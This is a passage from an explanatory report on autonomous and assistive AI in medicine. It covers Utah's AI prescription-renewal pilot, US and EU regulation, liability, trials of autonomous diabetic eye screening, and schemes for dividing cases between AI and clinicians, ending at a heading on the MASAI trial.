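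The College therefore says that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It opposes removing physician sign-off until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, wrong approvals, wrong refusals and effects on underserved groups. This is a higher standard than anyone sets for doctors who approve refills, though the College would presumably reply that doctors have had years of supervised training and can lose their licences.

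Accountability is the part of the case that would still hold if the software made fewer mistakes than doctors. Whyte told Nolan that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", and a patient harmed by a licensed doctor knows whom to complain about and whom to sue. But this argument only shows that somebody identifiable must answer for the decision. That could be a company with enough insurance, and the medical bodies don't really explain why it has to be a physician.

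The College warns of automation bias, meaning that clinicians may trust software's recommendations too much, and concludes that AI should support clinicians instead of replacing them. But if the warning is right, a physician who signs off AI renewals all day protects patients less than the College's letter assumes.

### The board's letter and the state's reply

The board wrote to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy on 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They said they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also said that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals beforehand, and that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden this duty. They recommended suspending the program immediately.

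The state answered the next day and refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office made these points:

- A licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care.
- Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of the safeguards they suggested.
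- The software could not start a prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, and had to pass complex cases to a physician.
- The state had no financial interest in the outcome and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and objected in a footnote that a letter like this should have come out of a public meeting.

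The state's reply convincingly defends the program as it stood in April, but the board was objecting to the plans for its later phases. In the final phase, physicians would see only a random sample of renewals. The letter says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase but gives no threshold for it. The College raised this concern in June, when it acknowledged the current physician review but objected to the plan to end it.

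The licensing board had the better case on consultation, and the state more or less admitted this by promising to involve the board in future. Smith told AP that the board's earlier treatment amounted to being told, "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it". AP also reported that the program's own five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The licensing board failed to stop the Doctronic pilot but gained a say in at least one later pilot. Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams, became the first company to meet the board before getting approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

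### Access and shortages

Utah's main argument for the pilot is that many patients can't easily see a physician, whom the medical bodies want to keep involved. *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports state officials' claim that AI will save money and time, especially in rural areas where doctors are scarce. Doctronic says a renewal nearly always takes less than 30 minutes from the first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy. An imperfect automated check is probably better than none for a patient who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

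The board's letter doesn't mention such patients. It compares the software with a careful doctor, but for some people the realistic alternative is a gap in treatment. The College at least mentions that interrupting a therapy can cause serious harm, as can wrongly continuing one.

In response to the access argument, Gerke, Parikh and Cohen agree that automated refill programs have helped patients keep taking several classes of drugs. However, patients also stop because of cost, side effects, complicated regimens or not understanding what the drug is for, and faster renewal fixes none of these. These other causes limit the benefit of faster renewal but don't remove it, and the pilot could measure how large the benefit is in Utah.

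Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts template bills for licensing medical AI, told AP that the resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, and the companies have an interest in letting AI do it, but neither interest is evidence about whether a given renewal is safe.

### Whether software may prescribe at all

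Federal law may already forbid what Utah is testing. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen note that under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, dispensing a prescription drug counts as "misbranding" unless a practitioner "licensed by law" has prescribed it. Misbranding can bring civil or criminal penalties. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper*, Gerke takes the phrase "licensed by law" to mean a licensed human, and says a state's waiver of its own rules does not make the practice legal under federal law. The three also think the system is probably a medical device, which would normally need FDA authorisation even for a pilot.

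Utah and Doctronic answer that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. This argument has some merit, because states do license prescribers. But a bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change federal law to let AI prescribe under certain conditions, which suggests that current law does not clearly allow it. The FDA had taken no enforcement action when Gerke commented. Its spokesperson told AP only that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central.

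Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is often quoted alongside these critics, but accepts in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that refills are lower-risk than diagnosis or surgery and are "ripe for automation". Bressman objects to the order of events, in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator, deploy the system and promise to study its performance later. Bressman compares this to American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how unevenly medical schools trained doctors and prompted common standards. Bressman thinks device regulation suits a tool that reads one kind of scan, but that a generative model that interprets tests, doses drugs and counsels patients is closer to a practitioner. Bressman therefore argues that such a model should need something like a licence, with national tests of competence before it starts and monitoring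 afterwards.

Passing a medical exam would not be enough for an AI to be licensed, because models that do well on exam questions can still give answers that are made up, flatter the user or vary for the same case. Bressman would allow AI to prescribe, possibly without supervision, once it had met licensing standards. The AMA's delegates have also asked for a study of licensing, though the rest of their policy largely rules out AI practising alone.

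### The four criteria in US law

Congress wrote a preference for human decisions into device law in 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Software for clinicians escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
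3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The criterion about images covers a lot of software that nobody would call autonomous. A tool that outlines a suspicious area for a radiologist is a device however carefully the radiologist checks its output. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. The requirement that the user be a health professional excludes software that advises patients directly from the exemption, which is why Bressman says that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's own definition of a device. The FDA can require evidence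 before a company sells a device, but software isn't illegal just because it is one.

The independent review criterion most directly reflects the medical bodies' view. The FDA recommends that, to meet it, the software or its labelling state who should use it and for which patients, what data it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites lists follow-up options after a mammogram. Its use isn't urgent, but it is still a device because the clinician isn't told which inputs it considered, how the cases were distributed across sites and kinds of patient, or which variables drove the recommendation.

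The legal criterion, though, is whether the software is *intended* to enable review, not whether clinicians carry out that review or have time for it. A program can meet the criterion even if its users click "accept" without opening the explanation.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA reissued its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, without asking for public comment, and corrected it on 29 January. Software that gives a single specific output or recommendation still fails the third criterion and is still legally a device, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the rules in some cases. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that, for developers, this has the same effect for now as a change in the software's legal status, but the agency can reverse it later.

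Risk scores benefit in the same way. The 2022 version treated a score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made the software a device. The new version drops that statement and gives examples of software the FDA will not regulate, including a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or added genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance sets no cutoff between "future" and "24 hours".

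The new version of the FDA's guidance still discusses automation bias, although lawyers disagree about whether it does. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* describes the discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions as removed, and concludes that more software will escape regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger say that the FDA moved the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth, and the guidance supports their account. Under independent review, it defines automation bias, warns that urgency makes it worse, and says that the FDA considers both the level of automation and the time pressure when it judges whether a clinician can really check the advice.

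Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so moving urgency to the fourth criterion loosens very little by itself and may even have closed a gap. The FDA now excuses software that fails the third criterion, but only if it fails by giving a single answer. If urgency counted only under the third criterion, a developer might argue that urgent software was excused too, but that argument fails with urgency under the fourth.

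The correction of 29 January deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the text on the third criterion. Some urgent software is still listed in the examples at the back as failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so the document is not fully consistent. In practice, urgent software is treated as before, and a program that reads the patient's record and raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device.

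### Human oversight in European law

The European Union regulates oversight more directly. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

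The Act requires less than the American College of Physicians wants. A person must be able to intervene, but for medical AI the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each decision first. An autonomous screening system could comply if trained staff monitored it and could switch it off. The requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

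Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to refuse or continue a treatment would probably have such an effect. There are exceptions, but when the decision uses health data, they require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

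Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision falls outside the article if a doctor weighs the system's output, but may fall within it if the doctor simply approves every output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where lenders drew strongly on it. A medical risk score that clinicians almost always follow looks similar. The ruling concerned credit, however, and a court might well treat a doctor's professional judgment differently.

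### Who is liable

When a clinician follows wrong advice, US courts judge malpractice by whether a reasonably careful clinician would have done the same. The software's recommendation is not a defence in itself, and it is a weak excuse if the software is exempt from device regulation, because the exemption assumes that clinicians rely on their own judgment. Doctors face the greatest legal risk when they depart from normal practice to follow an unusual recommendation. If the wrong advice matched normal practice, the patient will find it hard to show negligence. The patient may also sue the developer, but US courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes defective-product claims harder.

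A clinician who rejects correct advice and gives ordinary care instead is usually safe from liability under the same test. This gives clinicians an incentive to ignore good advice when it is unusual, which doesn't help patients or support the argument that clinicians add something. The incentive could reverse once most doctors in a specialty use a tool, because consulting it may become part of ordinary care, and a log showing that a doctor dismissed a correct warning would look bad to a jury. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how widespread use must be before that happens.

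Liability is hardest to assign when no clinician sees the patient's case. There is no individual medical judgment to examine, so any claim has to be against the company, the clinic offering the service or a physician supervising it remotely. Drug and device makers in the US can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was then responsible for informing the patient, but that defence makes little sense where there is no doctor.

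Doctronic's position shows how unsettled this is. Nolan reports that the company has malpractice insurance covering the AI, which the company says holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor. Yet Stanford Law School notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. The insurance pays only if somebody is found liable, and no one has tested whether a patient harmed by a wrong renewal could get past the disclaimer. The effect of Utah's waivers is also untested. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the state's licensing division agreeing not to enforce named practice laws against the companies, but a regulator's promise doesn't obviously prevent a patient from suing.

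A revised Product Liability Directive will give European patients a somewhat clearer route to compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, and one wrong recommendation from a system that is usually right may not be enough.

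Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that each prescription in Utah's acne pilot will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. For most patients, that clinician will not have seen the case before the prescription goes out. A court might hold the clinician responsible because of the signature, or it might decide that the company made the decision and only used the clinician's name.

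## The case for autonomy on narrow, tested tasks

Renewing a prescription safely can depend on almost anything in a patient's history, including unrecorded facts, whereas screening for diabetic eye disease means answering one question from four photographs. Michael Abràmoff, a retina specialist at the University of Iowa, argues that software can answer a question like this without a doctor. He developed the eye-screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018, then called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, and founded Digital Diagnostics, which sells it.

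On this view, software may decide alone if the question is narrow, there is an accepted standard for checking the answer, and a prospective study has shown that the system is safe. A prospective study recruits patients first and then tests the software on them, which is harder than testing it on stored images. The AMA's delegates rejected autonomous decision-makers in June 2026, but an older AMA profile of Abràmoff, *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, praised his system.

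### Patients who never reach a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, and treatment works best early. Yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had eye exams as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and 15 years of efforts had not raised the figure. An assistive tool helps an ophthalmologist read the images of patients who come in for an exam, but it does little for those who don't. For this reason, Digital Diagnostics' *The Past, Present and Future of Autonomous AI* claims that autonomous AI is better at expanding access. Abràmoff wants to reach every patient who needs care, "not just the ones that are currently visiting our clinics", as McKeough reports in *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care*.

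He also wants specialists to spend less time on healthy eyes. The AMA profile put the cost of screening at $220 with a specialist and $30 to $50 with the software. Specialists also miss cases. The pivotal trial's paper cites three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists using ophthalmoscopes found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Those studies involved different patients from the trial's, so they don't prove that the software is better.

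In *Autonomous vs. Assistive AI*, the company accepts that software operating without a human "safety net" must undergo far more stringent testing.

### From photograph to referral

An examination with the 2018 system goes like this:

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each retina twice, with one image centred on the optic nerve and one on the point of sharpest vision. The operators in the pivotal trial had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training.
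2. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the four images cover the right area and have good focus, colour and exposure. If they don't, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and can make three more.
3. A second algorithm looks for signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Separate detectors search for each kind of damage, and another model combines their findings.
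4. The system reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina. If the images are still too poor, it gives no diagnosis.
5. The clinic refers a patient with a positive result to an eye specialist. A patient with a negative result should return for screening in a year.

Patients without a usable image need a specialist too. There were 33 of them in the pivotal trial, and 10 had the disease.

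### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. After the AI exam, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs through dilated pupils and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's answer. The results for the 819 patients with complete data were:

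| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared | 25 | 556 |

The published sensitivity was 87.2%. The published specificity was 90.7%, slightly higher than the raw 89.5% because the statisticians corrected for the extra patients recruited with poorly controlled blood sugar. Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25 (4%) had the disease. Most of these cases were not urgent. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the software missed one of them. Adding the retinal scans raised that number to 51, of whom it missed four.

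These results exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 81.8%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. The researchers attributed the drop to photographs taken by novices, a more demanding reference standard and a less selected group of patients. These are all good reasons to require a prospective trial.

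The trial tested only the software's accuracy. Clinic staff never saw the software's answers, so the trial couldn't show whether patients would go to the specialist afterwards or keep more of their sight.

### Results from working clinics

Later studies examined what happens when the AI's result is used in patients' care. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 either to an AI exam during a diabetes appointment or to education and a referral to an eye-care provider. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group within six months. The 100% completion rate is partly due to the trial's design, because the patients had already agreed to take part and were at the clinic. But the advantage of putting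 the camera in the clinic is that it can be used to examine patients who are already there.

The follow-up figures are less clear. Of the 25 patients with a positive AI result, 16 (64%) saw an eye-care provider, which Wolf and colleagues compare with 22% in the control group. But the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the controls knew only that they were due a check. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the images, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 positive results were false positives.

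*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* reports a larger but non-randomised study of more than 17,000 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins Medicine. From 2019 to 2021, annual eye testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at sites that adopted the AI than at sites that didn't. Among Black patients, testing rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell slightly at the others. The sites may have differed in other ways, especially during a pandemic, but the pattern fits Abràmoff's claim about access.

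A randomised trial supports his claim about specialists' time. In Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues' (2023) *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, an overcrowded eye clinic in Bangladesh was randomly assigned to use or ignore the AI's result on each of 105 clinic days. On AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist-hour, against 1.14 on the other days. The 40% gain came from 331 patients who went home without seeing a specialist after the AI cleared them. Specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both kinds of day, though those they saw on AI days had more complex problems. The number of treatments scheduled per day did not rise (0.61 with the AI and 0.70 without), so there is no sign yet that the freed time led to more treatment.

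Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies of several systems. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI screening as under the usual arrangements, with a plausible range of 1.18 to 3.03. Leigh and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty, partly because some clinics added reminders or scheduling calls. They attribute much of the benefit to redesigned referrals and immediate results. A trial in Rwanda directly tested the effect of immediate results. The AI assessed every patient, but half received their results at once and the others after a few days. Referral attendance was 51.5% with immediate results and 39.6% with delayed results. A human grader in the clinic could also give immediate results, but few clinics have one.

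Uptake has been poor for a system with this much evidence. McKeough reports that LumineticsCore is in hundreds of US clinics, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of US patients with diabetes had any AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. Image quality is one obstacle. In a US study that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, IDx-DR could not grade 35% of images taken without dilating the pupils.

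Newer systems try to fix this. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three prospective studies of AEYE-DS, a competitor that needs only one photograph per eye and also works with a handheld camera. Its sensitivity was 92% to 93% and its specificity 89% to 94%, and it produced a result for more than 99% of patients. In the first study, 12% of patients had the disease, and 60% of those flagged had it. The advertised total of over 1,200 patients is somewhat overstated, because the 317 people in the second study had already taken part in the first. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also criticise IDx-DR for taking up to 30 minutes. Several of them work for AEYE-DS's manufacturer, so they have an interest in criticising a rival, but IDx-DR's own trial found that almost a quarter of patients needed dilation.

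### Earning permission and losing it

This position rests on graduated authority, under which a system gains permissions as evidence accumulates and loses them when its performance falls. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels. At first, the software only monitors and raises alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it can make recommendations, all of which a human reviews. With convincing evidence of safe and stable behaviour, it may act directly in clearly defined cases, under continued supervision. Utah's prescribing pilot follows a similar plan. Eye screening was permitted mainly because of one trial in which its results did not affect anyone's care.

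Much less has been written about reducing a system's autonomy than about increasing it. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, 2023) describes hospital committees that watch for drops in performance so that they can correct the system. A blog post by the company Zivian Health goes further and suggests that doctors help decide which patterns of failure should narrow or stop a tool's use.

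Autonomy makes failures harder to notice. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. In eye screening, specialists would soon notice a rise in false alarms but not in missed cases, because those patients don't reach them.

A small audit would not reliably detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose 12% of patients have the disease, specificity is 91% and sensitivity falls from 87% to 77%. The share of cleared patients who are ill then rises from 1.9% to 3.3%. In a sample of 100 cleared patients, that means about three missed cases instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A clinic would need to recheck many hundreds of negative results, or pool its data with other clinics, before it had good grounds to withdraw permission for autonomous use.

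### Use beyond the tested task

Critics worry that a system authorised for one task will be used for others. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 and over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, but Wolf and colleagues used it in a trial of people under 22. They had already tested it in young patients and found a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.3%. The specificity was about 11 points lower than in the adult trial, although the disease and the diagnostic question were the same.

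A new use needs new evidence, and developers have often provided it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes another prospective study, at eight primary care sites, which Digital Diagnostics funded when it moved to a handheld camera that takes one image per eye. The maker of iPredict-DR, another authorised system, is working on FDA clearances for glaucoma, macular degeneration and heart risk, according to Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy*. Requiring new evidence works well for products, but it does less to control how clinics use them. A busy nurse might photograph a patient with blurred vision, whom the pivotal trial would have excluded.

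### What a negative result leaves out

The software looks for one disease, so a negative result doesn't mean that a patient's eyes are healthy, though the patient may reasonably think it does. In the pivotal trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. It wasn't built to find either condition, and the researchers estimated that only about two of the 819 patients might have had glaucoma and gone without a referral.

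Defenders reply that the realistic alternative for many of these patients is no examination at all. This argument is persuasive in the case of patients who haven't seen an eye doctor in years, but not those who cancel a regular appointment because the AI test was clear. The test's name adds to this problem. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the test as detecting retinopathy, but later trials call it a "diabetic eye exam", and a completed exam counts towards US measures of clinic quality.

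Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, consulted 14 experts, who disagreed about how far a lack of follow-up treatment counts against screening. One thought the tool was still valuable as long as the doctor told patients that it gave only a preliminary assessment. Some feared "tiers of care", in which wealthier patients see a specialist and poorer ones get only the software. Sullivan (2026), commenting on their work in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, argues that trials should evaluate the whole path of care and set out follow-up duties in advance. That seems right, since a correct positive result does little for a patient who can't get treated.

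### The developer's interest

In *The Intersection of Health and Innovation*, Abràmoff (2024) discloses patents and his roles as founder, investor, director and consultant at Digital Diagnostics. He is also an author of the pivotal trial, which the company funded, and of the youth and Bangladesh trials. Payment also matters to the company, and *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues for "predictable sustainable financial incentives for AI creators".

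The pivotal trial had serious protections against this interest. An outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final, and the Wisconsin readers worked independently, so the company probably didn't distort the accuracy figures. But a developer can still choose which questions to study, and the trials have mostly counted exams, visits and referrals. McKeough writes in an AMA article that the system has helped prevent visual loss among more than 50,000 people, but none of these trials measured whether patients kept their sight.

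## The case for dividing patients between AI and clinicians

Abràmoff's eye-screening system gives an answer for every patient whose photographs are good enough. A hospital could use a model more selectively, letting it decide the kinds of cases where it has proved reliable and sending the rest to a clinician. The same program would then be autonomous for some patients and assistive for others, and some cases would never go through it.

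Most proposals to divide patients between AI and clinicians come from radiology and pathology, where specialists read long queues of images that often show nothing wrong. Vara, a Berlin company that sells breast-screening software, says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal.

### Role separation

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, argue for role separation, in which AI and radiologists do different work instead of both reading the same scan. Radiologists who see AI output are prone to relying on it too much, known as automation bias, and too little, which Rajpurkar and Topol call automation neglect. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release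 from the journal's publisher, RSNA. With role separation, radiologists would not have to make that judgement on many scans, but someone would still have to decide in advance which scans to give the AI.

The editorial describes three models:

- **AI-first:** the software does the opening part of the work, such as collecting the patient's history from the record, and a radiologist then interprets the scan.
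- **Doctor-first:** a radiologist reads the scan, and the software drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some patients alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favour case allocation, partly because they think the AI-first model needs software that handles clinical context much better than current systems do. Another reason is that a radiologist still has to open every case under the other two models, so only case allocation can take whole cases off the queue. Case allocation has three versions: the AI can rule out normal scans, a risk score can determine how many radiologists read a scan, or the system can route each scan by its complexity.

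They expect hospitals to mix the models. A trauma centre might have AI look at chest X-rays first overnight, and have doctors look first when they are teaching trainees.

Rajpurkar has a commercial interest as co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, but he has also pointed out a weakness in the argument. In *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), he says the evidence on radiologists' biases comes from narrow tools, and that models able to assess a whole scan might work better alongside people. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, tells Orenstein that the disappointing results show a need to train clinicians in using AI. Langlotz still thinks AI might best work alone on screening scans that are almost certainly normal, so he and Rajpurkar disagree less about how to divide the cases than about why.

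### Which patients go where

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) offer the more detailed plan in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. They also assign patients to one of three pathways (AI only, clinician only, or both), and they call the rules for choosing a pathway delegation criteria.

Earlier rules depended mostly on the model's confidence. A 2023 system called CoDoC uses the AI's answer if the AI is confident and otherwise leaves the case entirely to a clinician. Jia and colleagues object that this treats a confident finding of cancer the same as a confident finding of no cancer, although a mistake has very different consequences in each case. They also think that a proposal to let AI report only the chest X-rays it confidently calls normal wastes its ability to spot disease that people miss. The design closest to their own is a 2022 system for mammograms.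 The AI reports scans it is confident are normal, sends radiologists the rest without its prediction, and warns them if they pass over a lesion it is confident about. This design also doesn't take into account who the patient is.

Their criteria combine six factors. The example is COBIx, a program that sorts slides of bowel biopsies into one normal and four abnormal categories.

| Factor | Question for the hospital | Answer for COBIx |
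|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Can we define the inputs, outputs and patients exactly? | Stained colon and rectal slides from adults |
| Clinical context | What does the model not know about the patient? | Transplant history and what the endoscopist saw |
| Criticality | How much harm would a wrong answer do? | A pathologist sees anything that might be cancer |
| Confidence | Does a higher score mean a more reliable answer? | Only confident normals can skip the pathologist |
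| AI's failure modes | Which cases does the model tend to get wrong? | A pathologist takes any condition it proves poor at detecting |
| Human failure modes | Where do clinicians need help? | Not used, because pathologists' errors follow no clear pattern |

Suppose COBIx classifies a slide as normal with high confidence. The software issues the report if the endoscopist also saw a normal bowel, but a pathologist reads the slide if the endoscopist saw something abnormal. Because the endoscopy is a separate observation, it can reveal errors that the model's confidence score would not. This check helps least with diseases that look normal through an endoscope, such as microscopic colitis, where the slide may be the only evidence.

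Between 30% and 40% of these biopsies are normal, so the possible saving is large. But Jia and colleagues describe a potential workflow and report no results from using it on patients. All three contributors to the biopsy example have worked for or co-founded the company Histofy.

### The deferral rule

Underneath these criteria is a simple algorithm. The version that clears only normal cases works like this:

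1. Developers run the finished model on past cases with known answers. Each case gets a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that disease is more likely.
2. They choose a threshold, *t*. The miss rate at *t* is the number of diseased cases scoring below *t*, divided by all diseased cases. They set *t* as high as they can while keeping the miss rate acceptable.
3. When a new case arrives, the software checks that it is the right kind of image and of good enough quality. If it fails, a clinician takes it.
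4. If the score is below *t*, the software reports the case as normal.
5. Otherwise it defers, which means it passes the case to a clinician.

A rule like CoDoC's adds a second threshold near the top of the scale, above which the software decides that disease is present.

A Danish study gives real numbers for the choice of *t*. Louis Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial tool on chest X-rays from 1,961 hospital patients, of which 1,231 were abnormal and 730 were not, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). With the threshold set for 99.9% sensitivity, the tool cleared 24.5% of the normal X-rays. At 98% sensitivity it cleared 52.7%. In round numbers:

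| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 1,781 |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 1,551 |

Moving to the looser threshold saves radiologists from reading another 230 X-rays, but 24 of those are abnormal. A hospital considering this change should look at the abnormal rate in that extra batch, which is about 10%, compared with about 6% for all the X-rays cleared at 98%. One patient in the extra batch was a 67-year-old woman with a tumour. The radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan.

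Radiologists had reported 158 of the abnormal X-rays as unremarkable, over six times as many as the AI cleared at 98% sensitivity. But when the researchers set the AI to miss as many X-rays as the radiologists had, its misses were more serious on average. Plesner attributes this to radiologists knowing why the patient came in when they interpret an image, and argues that software that reports alone therefore has to be more sensitive than they are. At 98% sensitivity or above, the AI had a lower rate of critical misses than the radiologists.

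The threshold's effect also depends on how many patients have abnormal X-rays. In this hospital group 63% of X-rays were abnormal, but the usual figure for preventive chest X-rays is between 1% and 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. If 10% of 1,000 people had an abnormal X-ray and the tool were as accurate as in Denmark, at 98% sensitivity it would clear 474 normal X-rays and 2 abnormal ones. Clinicians would have nearly half of the X-rays taken off their workload, and fewer than one in 200 of those cleared would be abnormal. Automatic clearing therefore suits screening better than a hospital ward.

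### A year of chest X-rays in the NHS

Plesner wanted a prospective test before hospitals used such a rule widely. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran one at five British hospital sites with a different product. It was a silent trial, so the AI's output did not affect care. Over 12 months the software assessed 63,083 chest X-rays and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

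Storey and colleagues give this as a miss rate of 0.05%, but that figure divides the misses by all 63,083 X-rays, including the 50,661 that a radiologist would read anyway. For a patient whose X-ray the software clears, the risk is

31 / 12,422 = 0.25%

or about one in 400. This may still be acceptable, given how often radiologists' reports miss things, but it is five times the published rate. The true figure could be higher, because the reviewers looked only at disagreements and would not have found anything that the software and the radiologist both missed. Storey and colleagues suggest moving the cleared X-rays down the queue. A radiologist would then read them later, which is a more cautious step than leaving them unread.

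### The MASAI trial

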